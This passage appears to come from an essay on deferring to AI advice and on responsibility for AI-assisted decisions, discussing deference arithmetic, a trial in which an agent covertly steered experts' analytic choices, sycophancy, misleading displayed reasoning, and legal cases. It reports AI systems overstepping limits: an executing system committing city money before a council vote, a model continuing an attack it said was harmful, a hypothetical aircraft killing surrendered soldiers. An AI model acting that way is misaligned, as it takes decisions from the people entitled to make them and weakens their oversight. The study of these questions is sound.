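They disagree on 34 questions, and the adviser is right on 27 of these, or 79 per cent. If she always defers, she gets 90 right. If she overrides the adviser in a fraction *f* of the disagreements, chosen at random, her accuracy is

$$0.63 + 0.27(1-f) + 0.07f = 0.90 - 0.20f$$

So if she overrides it half the time, she gets 80 right, and if she always does, she is back to 70. This doesn't depend on the assumption that their mistakes are unrelated. Even if she were right on all ten questions that the adviser gets wrong, they would disagree on 40 questions and the adviser would be right on 30 of those.

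She can beat the adviser only by choosing when to override it. If she overrides it five times and is right four times, her total rises to 93. If she overrides it ten times and is right four times, it falls to 88. To beat the adviser, she has to be right more than half the times she overrides it. People are often bad at judging when to do this, as were the clinicians who overrode formulas.

### What disagreement is worth

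The main alternative to preemption is the total evidence view, on which an authority's verdict is one reason among others, though often a very strong one. The track-record argument assumes that weighing reasons will sometimes lead people to overrule the authority, but people who weigh them correctly may never do so. Suppose the staff member thinks beforehand that yes and no are equally likely, and that the adviser and she are each as accurate on questions where the answer is yes as where it is no. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the adviser's answer when she disagrees are

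$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} = \frac{27}{7}$$

or 79 per cent. When she agrees, they are 21 to 1, or about 95 per cent, which is also what Iizuka's formula gives for a source of 90 per cent and a filter of 70 per cent. She should accept the adviser's answer every time, just as Zagzebski recommends. But she also knows which answers are less safe, whereas someone who discards her own opinion is 90 per cent confident in all of them. If the council pays non-refundable deposits only when it is at least 85 per cent sure of the facts, the difference would affect what it does in 34 cases out of 100.

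Defenders of preemption have a good reply. Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority* that a layperson normally has reason to think the authority has already evaluated her evidence, and done it better. If so, adding her own opinion would count the same evidence twice. In the example, her mistakes would then be related to the adviser's. The adviser could be right nine times in ten whether she agreed or not, so her disagreement would be no evidence that the adviser was wrong. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether she knows something the authority doesn't.

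Dormandy (2017) raises a different objection in *Epistemic Authority*. She argues that people who have good reasons for a belief but don't base it on them lose some of their justification, and proposes that they base the belief on those reasons as well as on the authority. If the staff member has seen a painter's bill from 1962, for example, it would be odd for her to believe in the redecoration only because the adviser mentioned it. The bill would still support the date if the adviser turned out to be unreliable.

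### Lange's objections and his four conditions

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems could be authorities, because they are demonstrably more reliable than their users in a particular field. But he thinks three familiar objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is a machine:

- **Uncritical deference.** Authorities make mistakes and may overlook something the layperson knows. An AI system's record of success, together with its hidden workings, can make people think it has already considered everything.
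- **Entrenchment.** People can get stuck with a bad authority. Lange says that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt to warn users, and may also select the other information that users see.
- **Lost reasons.** A doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis and stops thinking about her own reasons is left with a conclusion and nothing to support it.

The strongest objection to the track-record argument is the one about uncritical deference, because it concerns accuracy. But it mainly shows that people may overestimate a system, and a defender of preemption can agree that people should find out how good a system is before deferring to it. The claim about hesitation isn't true of all systems. A score of 0.8 indicates uncertainty, and a language model can write that it is unsure, though it may do so at the wrong moments. The problem of lost reasons affects the dating score more than the adviser,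 which gives plenty of reasons, though they aren't always the ones that produced its recommendation.

Lange recommends a version of the total evidence view. A user should withhold or reconsider her deference if any of these conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
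3. A human or artificial authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, she should defer. Lange thinks this keeps experts mentally engaged, which may help them maintain their skills. He thinks it also gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral values. He admits that few current systems fully qualify as authorities. Medical imaging systems come close if they have a narrow task, have passed rigorous clinical tests and give doctors a way to question odd results.

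### Applying the conditions

The staff member can apply the first condition to the dating score if its developers have published which kinds of painting they tested it on. If they tested it only on frescoes and the lobby mural is in oil on canvas, she should be wary. The adviser answers questions on almost anything, so it has no such clear boundary, and good results on questions of law are little evidence that it knows about a local lobby.

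She can hardly apply the second condition by herself, because one mural can't reveal a recurring error. She has to rely on other users and on people who test such systems. The third condition requires her to judge whether a dissenting historian is about as reliable as the adviser, which is again the problem of choosing between experts. She could consult a second language model, but if she keeps asking models until one disagrees, she will probably find a reason not to defer to any answer she dislikes.

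The fourth condition seems the most useful, and is fairly easy to apply to the score because the score is based only on pigment and brushwork. A probability of 0.8 means odds of four to one that the hedge dates from after 1950. Suppose a retired caretaker remembers seeing it as a boy in the 1940s, and that this memory is twice as likely if the hedge is that old. The odds fall to four to two, or 67 per cent. Suppose instead that she finds a 1941 bill for painting a hedge in the lobby, which is 40 times as likely if the hedge is that old. The odds become four to 40, and the probability of a later date falls to 9 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that relevant evidence may not be strong enough to change the answer. Lange's condition applies to both the memory and the bill, but doesn't determine how much weight she should give either.

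It is often unclear what the adviser has taken into account. Lange suggests giving it the new evidence and asking again. This is sensible, but language models tend to agree with their users (sycophancy), so a changed answer may be a response to the user's confidence rather than to the evidence. The user could check by presenting weak evidence in the same confident tone.

### Whether "otherwise defer" brings preemption back

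Suppose none of the four conditions holds. The hedge's brushwork seems to the staff member to match the rest of the mural, but the score is already based on a better analysis of the brushwork than she can make. Under Lange's rule she should defer, so her impression makes no difference to what she believes. She should do the same under preemption, for the reason Constantin and Grundmann give. They defend only a limited version of preemption, so Lange's rule seems closer to their view than his description of AI outputs as "contributory" reasons suggests.

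One difference is that Lange expects the user to keep her own reasons in view, so that she can notice when something has gone wrong. This matters most when a verdict looks absurd. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, considers expert claims that strike a layperson as obviously false or outrageous, which seem to give her a perfect reason to doubt that they come from real expertise. He still argues that laypeople shouldn't use their own reasons about the subject when an expert has spoken. But if the adviser said that the mural was overpainted in 1911, the staff member would need to use her knowledge that it was finished in 1936 to see the mistake. She would be using that knowledge as evidence about both the hedge and the adviser.

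Lange's rule is therefore best understood as preemption with exceptions. This is a minor fault in a rule for busy people, who may do worse if they try to weigh everything in their heads. But staff who follow the rule ignore ordinary disagreements with the adviser, which can be a warning that something is wrong. They could keep most of this warning by writing down their own answer before they see the adviser's, and by looking further when the two differ and a mistake would be serious.

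### Passing on what others have justified

A user who defers only when she should may still hold a true belief without knowing why it is true. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes holding such a belief from reflective knowledge, which requires access to good reasons for the belief. Nobody can have reflective knowledge of everything. Commuters cross a bridge without checking the calculations, and the engineers who design it rely on equations that others have proved. Hila argues that this reliance works because people meet two duties, to apply the highest standards of reasoning in their own field and to check that their sources are reliable elsewhere.

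On this view, language models reliably transmit information that people have already justified, but don't grasp the reasons for it. Hila worries that if people in every field accept reliable answers without understanding them, fewer and fewer people will be able to supply the reasons everyone else depends on.

"Transmission" fairly describes the adviser's remark about 1962, if an archivist once established the date. It doesn't fit the dating score, because nobody had worked out the hedge's age before. Nor does it fit Ithaca's dates for the disputed Athenian decrees, which the researchers had removed from its training data. A language model trained with rewards for correct proofs can also find a proof that isn't in its training text, and a mathematician who follows the proof then has the reasons as well as the result. Hila allows that models can find new patterns and hypotheses, but says these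 count as knowledge only once people can explain them.

That requirement may be too strict. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), which criticises a similar argument about language models, points out that human knowledge has always depended on testimony, instruments, archives and communities that correct mistakes. It suggests assessing the whole practice in which people use the machine, though it doesn't conclude that everything a machine produces is knowledge. The staff could have good grounds for believing the dating score because it has done well on paintings of known date, even if nobody can explain which features of the brushwork produced the 0.8. Hila's own account allows this, since it accepts checking a source's reliability where people can't evaluate the claim itself.

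The staff member can ask where the adviser's date of 1962 came from, rather than rely only on a record of reliability. If the adviser names a file in the city archive, someone can check it, and the council will no longer need the adviser's word for the date.

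## Whose decision it is when people work with AI: the experiments

A rule about when to defer helps only people who notice that they are deferring. In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* reported a trial that tested whether experts defer to an AI agent on choices with no right answer, and whether the experts' own accounts show it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that in such work the agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

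### The coin-flip trial

Fifty professional analysts, whose work is to estimate from data whether one thing caused another, spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's system for writing and running programs. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative with a subsidised advisory service, in which about 40 per cent of its members had enrolled. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or close it. It would extend the service if the service raised productivity by roughly 3 to 4 per cent, but it hadn't said how to measure productivity, so choosing a measure was the first of four choices the analysts had to make. The table gives the options and how often analysts sided with the agent, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026).

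| Choice | One option | The other option | Sided with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Comparison | Change over time on enrolled farms, set against the change on other farms | Direct comparison of the two groups, adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members | 81% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce | 90% |

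A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. In an invented example, enrolled farms harvest 5 per cent more and spend 4 per cent more per hectare. The 5 per cent rise in yield per hectare is enough for the board, but yield per unit of cost rises by only about 1 per cent (1.05 / 1.04), which is not enough.

For each analyst and each choice, a virtual coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to raise the subject when the analysis reached that point and to make the strongest honest case for its side. It was forbidden to falsify data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Another coin flip set its position on the final recommendation. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed, according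 to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

If the agent had no influence, analysts would have ended up on its side about half the time. They did so 86 per cent of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues also calculated a flip rate, which is the difference the coin made to how often people chose a given option *A* over its rival *B*:

$$P(A \mid \text{agent favours } A) - P(A \mid \text{agent favours } B) \approx 0.86 - 0.14 = 0.72$$

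The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.83, so the effect is large even at the lower end. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, about 72 per cent of the choices would have been different if the coin had landed the other way. The analysts would have made the other 28 per cent either way, and the coin matched half of those by chance.

In 38 cases an analyst had taken a side before the agent did. The analyst then switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed, and 6 per cent of the time when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. When the agent argued against two choices in the plan, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

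The coin had less direct effect on the final recommendation. Of the analysts whose agent favoured extending the service, 54 per cent recommended extending it, compared with 36 per cent of those whose agent favoured closure. The estimated effect is 17 points after rounding, with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. In a trial of 50 people, this leaves it uncertain whether there was a direct effect. According to 新智元, the researchers think that once analysts had an estimate, their recommendation depended mostly on whether it reached the board's 3 to 4 per cent.

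An analysis outside the registered plan supports this explanation. The coin flips on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. So the agent could steer the recommendation without having to win an argument about it. In terms of Dewey's stages, the agent had most of its influence on the framing and the evidence, before anyone settled the question.

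### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts had to explain each choice without looking back at the conversation. They remembered most of their choices accurately, but 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. When asked about the recommendation, 52 per cent rated it as more their own than the agent's. Average confidence was 71 out of 100 among analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices and 73 among those who had resisted at least once, so confidence did not indicate how much the agent had contributed.

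The 15 per cent is less damning than it looks, because the question was about reasons, and few people cite a colleague when they give theirs. An analyst asked why she used yield per hectare can properly answer with a good argument for it, whoever thought of it first. The rating of ownership is harder to excuse, since the coins predicted most of the recommendations. It is a problem for these people's self-knowledge as well as for their clients.

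The trial was limited to one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started, though this matters little for an effect as large as 72 points. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither experience, education, self-rated skill nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, but with 50 people the trial could easily have missed such differences.

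The researchers had also ordered the agent to take sides. When they ran it without those orders, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. An agent without such orders therefore has leanings too, and many teams using the same one could reach the same conclusion and mistake this for independent agreement. The 91 per cent figure does not measure how hard the agent would argue for those leanings without being told to.

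### Persuasion or deference

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just deferred to the agent. Suppose the agent points out that the cooperative is short of land. An analyst who chooses yield per hectare because she sees why the shortage favours it has been persuaded, while one who chooses it because she presumes the agent knows best has deferred. Every agent in the trial argued for its side, so both kinds of analyst would have made the same choices and could have repeated the same arguments afterwards.

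The coin flips separate the agent's influence from what the analysts would have done anyway. To separate persuasion from deference, the researchers would have needed another group whose agent recommended options without giving reasons. If that group had also followed the agent 86 per cent of the time, the arguments would have made little difference. When Landes and colleagues made this comparison with moral advice, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none. Reasons might matter more to analysts choosing how to weight farms, because they might find it harder to think of the reasons for themselves.

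Some evidence suggests that people go along with AI systems. KIberblick reports that analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39 per cent of the choices. The agent stated its view first in 77 per cent of the choices, when many analysts probably had no view yet. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found AI systems reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters in experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The AI systems' advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited a system to human speed and message length, coached human experts could match it.

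Even if the analysts were persuaded, they may not have weighed the options. A juror who hears only the prosecution may find its case convincing, but might have found the defence equally convincing had she heard only that. An analyst who compared both options and thought one was better would have chosen it whichever way the coin landed. The high flip rate suggests that most analysts either didn't compare the options or thought neither was better.

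In the second case, it would be reasonable to use the agent's suggestion to break a tie, but less reasonable to do so four times in a row when the choices together determine whether the service reaches the board's threshold. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, says that before putting his name to an analysis he wants to be able to explain how its conclusions might change under the alternatives. An analyst who had followed the agent's suggestion on every tie could still explain this, and the board would then know how much depended on choices that could have gone either way.

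A persuasive human colleague might have had a similar effect. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the listed price had influenced them, but the agents mostly denied it and cited the property's features and their professional judgement.

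Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments that compare the two kinds of adviser more directly. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner whom the researchers described as either a chatbot or another person. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's initial opinion. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that they saw no point in arguing with something whose position they took to be fixed. If this is right, a machine may persuade people more easily because they don't bother to answer its arguments, even if they think it no wiser than a human being.

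### What 400,000 coding sessions record

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) seems to show people firmly in charge. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and credited each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and about 20 per cent of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

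People who knew more about the task delegated more of the work. Each prompt led the agent to take about five actions in a typical novice session and about 12 in an expert session. Expert sessions were also about twice as likely to end in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests. This suggests that people can delegate much of the execution without losing track of what they want. But the model rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

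By this classification, the analysts' four choices in the coin-flip trial were planning decisions, since they concerned which approach to take. A transcript can show people making most such decisions even if a coin flip can change 72 per cent of them, because the transcript shows who stated or approved a decision, while the coin flips show what caused it. If an analyst types "use yield per hectare" after hearing the agent's case for it, a reader of the transcript may well credit her with the decision, even though she would have typed something else had the coin landed the other way. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) makes the related point that conversation records show what users say next but mostly don't show their private beliefs or later decisions.

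The two studies also looked at different situations. Most people who open Claude Code presumably have a project of their own. A lawyer who wants a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts has already made a planning decision without the agent. The analysts, by contrast, were working on a stranger's problem in an unfamiliar field, and the researchers had chosen points where either option was defensible. The 86 per cent therefore applies to open choices on which the agent recommends one option, not to how often people follow agents in general. A session may contain only a few such choices.

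However, those few decisions may matter most, and a percentage counts all decisions equally. The city clerk decides that the council needs a report on the mural and that it should cover three options. The executing system decides which objections to leave out. The clerk has made two planning decisions and the system one execution decision, but the omitted objections may change the vote. If an agent gives every farm equal weight without mentioning it, a reader of the transcript might not list that decision at all.

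### Tasks with right answers

The coin-flip trial can't show whether the agent's influence made the choices worse, because neither option was wrong. It does allow a rough comparison of the rest of the work. Six of the 11 analysts who worked without AI made serious errors of method or coding, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with the agent. The group without AI was very small and, according to 新智元, its members had chosen to work that way, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

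Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments, run before today's agents, on how well people and AI perform together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference, measured as Hedges' *g* (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results), was −0.23, with a confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. Combining the two brought gains when people alone were better than the AI and losses when the AI alone was better.

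The arithmetic of deference predicts these losses for people who can't tell when a better adviser is wrong. If the pattern still holds, losses should have become more common as AI improved. There are exceptions, such as the two graduate students who did better with Ithaca than it did alone. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. Comparison with the better of the two is also a demanding test, because a doctor who works with a more accurate program may do worse than the program but better than she would have done alone.

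Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, looked more closely at what people do with a wrong answer. Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition from slow deliberation, and Shaw and Nave add a "System 3", artificial thinking outside the brain. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and deliberation. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

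*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which participants could consult an AI assistant and researchers varied whether its answers were right. Accurate advice improved people's performance, while faulty advice made them do worse than people without an assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice also makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial incentive to be accurate.

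The only argument for the ball costing ten cents looks good but isn't, so these experiments come closer than the coin-flip trial to showing deference. But the researchers had rigged the assistant. Someone whose usual assistant gets nearly all such questions right will do well by accepting its answers unchecked. "Surrender" seems a harsh name for this, though it is fairer when the person could check the answer in a few seconds and doesn't.

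*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* distinguishes surrender from cognitive offloading in general, such as using a notebook to save effort. In surrender, the outside answer replaces the user's judgement instead of supporting it. The analysts offloaded their programming, which probably spared some of them serious mistakes. But they could hand over the four choices just as easily as the code, and in the same conversation.

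### When a system shows its reasoning

Many AI systems now display some of the working behind an answer, often as a summary or as short labels such as "evaluating". Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this can encourage people to defer. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. They think phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system seem able to reason, and so seem like something a person could hand a judgement to. That alone isn't enough to make people defer, since they know other humans can reason but don't ask most of them to calculate a dose of medicine. On this account, people defer when they also believe the system knows more than they do. The displayed working then seems to justify the answer, although it may not describe how the model reached it.

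Lack and colleagues draw mainly on studies of doctors. In one, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts responded that "the model must know something I don't". In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made laypeople more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its wrong advice. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting parts of a model's reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but also made incorrect ones more persuasive.

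In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they trusted the system more were more likely to follow its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so reported trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation. People tended to trust the system more if they used its explanations and less if they used the underlying evidence. This doesn't show that explanations create trust, because trust may also affect what people choose to use. One participant reported, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

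The physicians' resistance is compatible with the coin-flip trial, where experience didn't reliably help, because a physician can recognise a wrong diagnosis, while both of the analysts' options were defensible. With no error to detect, the analysts would have needed to notice that an argument was missing, which is harder than noticing a bad one.

Lack and colleagues conclude that people should actively discourage asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. This goes too far, at least for choices like the analysts' or the council's. The agent in the trial gave honest reasons, and KIberblick reports that its influence came from arguing for only one option. Without the reasons, the analysts would have had only a recommendation and even less to assess. A councillor who receives the adviser's two pages on the screen can check them against the mural and the file, but she still needs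 to find out what the adviser could have written in favour of leaving the wall as it is.

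## Responsibility for decisions made with AI

Suppose the council votes to leave the mural uncovered, and the city loses the deposit its executing system paid. Residents may want an explanation, an apology, their money back or somebody's resignation. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deserve praise and blame for what they do voluntarily, and that either force or ignorance can make an act involuntary. Philosophers now usually state this as two conditions. Under the control condition, people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough influence to prevent it. The knowledge condition also requires that they knew what they were doing and what might come of it, or were at fault for not knowing. Aristotle mentions lawmakers who doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offenders could have stayed sober.

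The clerk seems to meet the control condition, because she started the system and could have told it not to spend anything. But she didn't know that it would pay a deposit before the vote. Whether she should have known depends on what the supplier had told her and how the system had behaved before.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to answer although no person meets the usual conditions for answering. Andreas Matthias brought the idea into the debate about AI with *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

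1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour well enough.
2. The maker and operator of an ordinary machine can do this between them. The maker answers for faults, and the operator for ignoring the manual.
3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither of them can predict or fully control what it does later.
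4. So neither is responsible for harm that results from what it has learned.
5. The machine isn't responsible either.
6. So nobody is.

Matthias thought that societies would have to give up such machines or live with the gap.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft guided by AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, perhaps because it calculated that guarding them would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets. The commander sent it out but didn't choose the target, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less her orders determine what it does. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow argues that the ethics of war allow an army to kill only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths,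 so using such weapons would be wrong.

Responsibility for what a machine does depends largely on what counts as predicting its behaviour. An owner who lets an unfamiliar dog loose among small children is to blame if it bites one, even though she couldn't have said which child or when, because she could foresee that kind of harm. Since AISI published its account of the July 2026 attack, testers who give a similar model internet access and don't monitor it can hardly claim to be surprised if it does something similar. The responsibility gap therefore shrinks as people learn what their systems tend to do. It may not close completely, because a commander could test the aircraft thoroughly, have good reason to expect it to spare prisoners, and still find that it had killed some.

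Sparrow's case seems different from an accident, such as the collapse of a sound bridge in an unprecedented storm, because the aircraft picked out the soldiers and attacked them in pursuit of a goal. The demand that somebody answer for such an act, beyond paying compensation, is strongest when the system is enough of an agent for the act to look like a wrong, but not enough of one to be blamed. The responsibility gap argument is therefore mostly about minimal agents that are not moral agents.

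### Replies to the argument

In *Instrumental Robots* (2020), Sebastian Köhler accepts that some robots are agents of a limited kind, but thinks that people use them as instruments. He was replying to Sven Nyholm, who had suggested that people who supervise a robot act together with it, so that the rules for joint action determine who is responsible. On Köhler's view, the user is responsible, much as someone who set a dog on a neighbour would be. This view works well for deliberate harm but less well for harm that the user neither intended nor expected, because using something as an instrument doesn't guarantee control over it. It can also be unclear whose instrument a system is. A program that rejects job applicants serves both the employer who licenses it and the company that built it, and each may say that the other was using it.

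In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists. He thinks responsibility is a flexible set of practices and draws on the philosopher David Shoemaker, who distinguishes three: asking whether an act reflects someone's character, whether she can give her reasons for it, and whether others may fairly blame or penalise her. The clerk's instruction may show no flaw in her character, for example, but she can still explain why she gave it. Tigard suggests people could extend some of these practices to machines by correcting them or refusing to deal with them.

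But these practices may not give victims everything they are owed. The families of Sparrow's soldiers could hear the commander's reasons and watch engineers repair the aircraft, and still find nobody they could fairly blame. Tigard is right if the families are owed only an explanation, compensation and a safer aircraft, but the responsibility gap remains if they are owed someone to blame. Engineers would also repair a faulty boiler, so repairing the aircraft hardly seems to count as holding it responsible.

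Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, focus on the organisation that uses AI. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost, and argue that AI doesn't create ethics sinks by itself; people do, through their decisions about the technology and the institution. For example, a city creates a gap in responsibility if it gives a system a means of payment without deciding who approves payments. Schmitz and Bryson want public bodies to keep clear human lines of accountability, ensure that staff can check whether a system is working correctly, and use AI only where it doesn't damage the body's legitimacy or its long-term ability to look after the public. They argue that only humans can be held accountable because accountability requires someone who responds to penalties, as officials do when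 they risk losing their jobs or liberty.

This is sound advice for preventing gaps, but it doesn't always help after harm has occurred. When many officials contribute to a decision, each can blame another, which political theorists call the "problem of many hands". Holding the whole institution responsible avoids this problem, but then every individual can carry on as before, and when a city pays compensation, the money comes from its taxpayers. Clear accountability can also fall on someone who had very little control.

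Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what real control would require in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may hold her morally responsible for its effects.

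On this account, a person who presses a button without understanding the system doesn't have meaningful control of it, but someone who never watches it work may. The booking fails the tracking condition because the council's right to decide was a reason to wait, and the system didn't respond to it. It also fails the tracing condition if nobody at city hall realised the system could commit money.

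Tracking is difficult because people's reasons conflict. The workers' descendants and the painter's family would want the system to respond to different things, so someone has to decide whose reasons count before anyone can check whether it tracks them. Checking is also hard. In replays of the July attack, a model continued even though its answers stated that the attack would do harm, so its answers were a poor guide to which reasons it responded to. Both conditions can also be met to different degrees, with no agreed point at which control becomes meaningful.

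### When the nearest person takes the blame

Some philosophers worry that nobody will be responsible for decisions made with AI, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people will blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

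One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, put the aircraft into a stall. The pilots made mistakes, but automation had taken away most of their chances to practise and then left them in control when the speed sensors had failed. Attributing the crash only to "pilot error" leaves out the people who designed the system to work this way.

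Responsibility for the death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is less clear. An Uber self-driving test car hit her as she walked her bicycle across a road. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. American investigators also found that Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside marked crossings, and that Uber had switched off the car's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors brought no charge against the company. The driver was at fault, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat, but the company controlled far more of what went wrong than she did.

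Elish's warning also applies to the clerk. Her name is on the instruction, so she is the easiest person to blame for the deposit, but somebody else may have bought the system, connected it to the city's account and left out a spending limit.

### Rulings on risk scores, credit scores and a chatbot

Courts have to decide who is responsible for a decision even when philosophers disagree. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard the case of a man whom the state accused of being the driver in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied this and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing information about him with data on a similar group. His scores were high on all three of its scales. The report included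 a warning that the scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence". The trial judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation and imposed six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a score whose workings were a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had given other, independent reasons, so the score had not been "determinative". It also ruled that judges may not use the score to decide how severe a sentence is, and that they should explain that it is only one factor among many, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that judges could follow these limits. He told ProPublica, in an article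 Urban Milwaukee carried as *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, that a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal.

The trial judge said that he would have passed the same sentence without the scores. He may have been right, but he could hardly have known. In the coin-flip trial, a coin decided which position the agent took on certain choices. Most of the analysts' recommendations followed from those choices, yet about half the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own. Whether a score determined a sentence is a question about causes, and the court relied mainly on the judge's own account of his reasons to answer it.

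In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), looked at what users of a score do with it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", with some exceptions. In this case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the weights behind it secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions.

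If the matter had ended there, nobody could have explained the refusal to her, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, said it hadn't decided anything. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court as noting that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU left the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this refusal and whether an exception applied, as MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains.

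The CJEU's test relies less on people's accounts of themselves, because a court can examine how often lenders depart from the score. If a bank employee has rejected nearly everyone below a certain score, that is evidence that the score determines most of her decisions, even if she sincerely believes that she weighs every application. It isn't proof, because an employee who checked every file carefully would also nearly always agree with a very accurate score.

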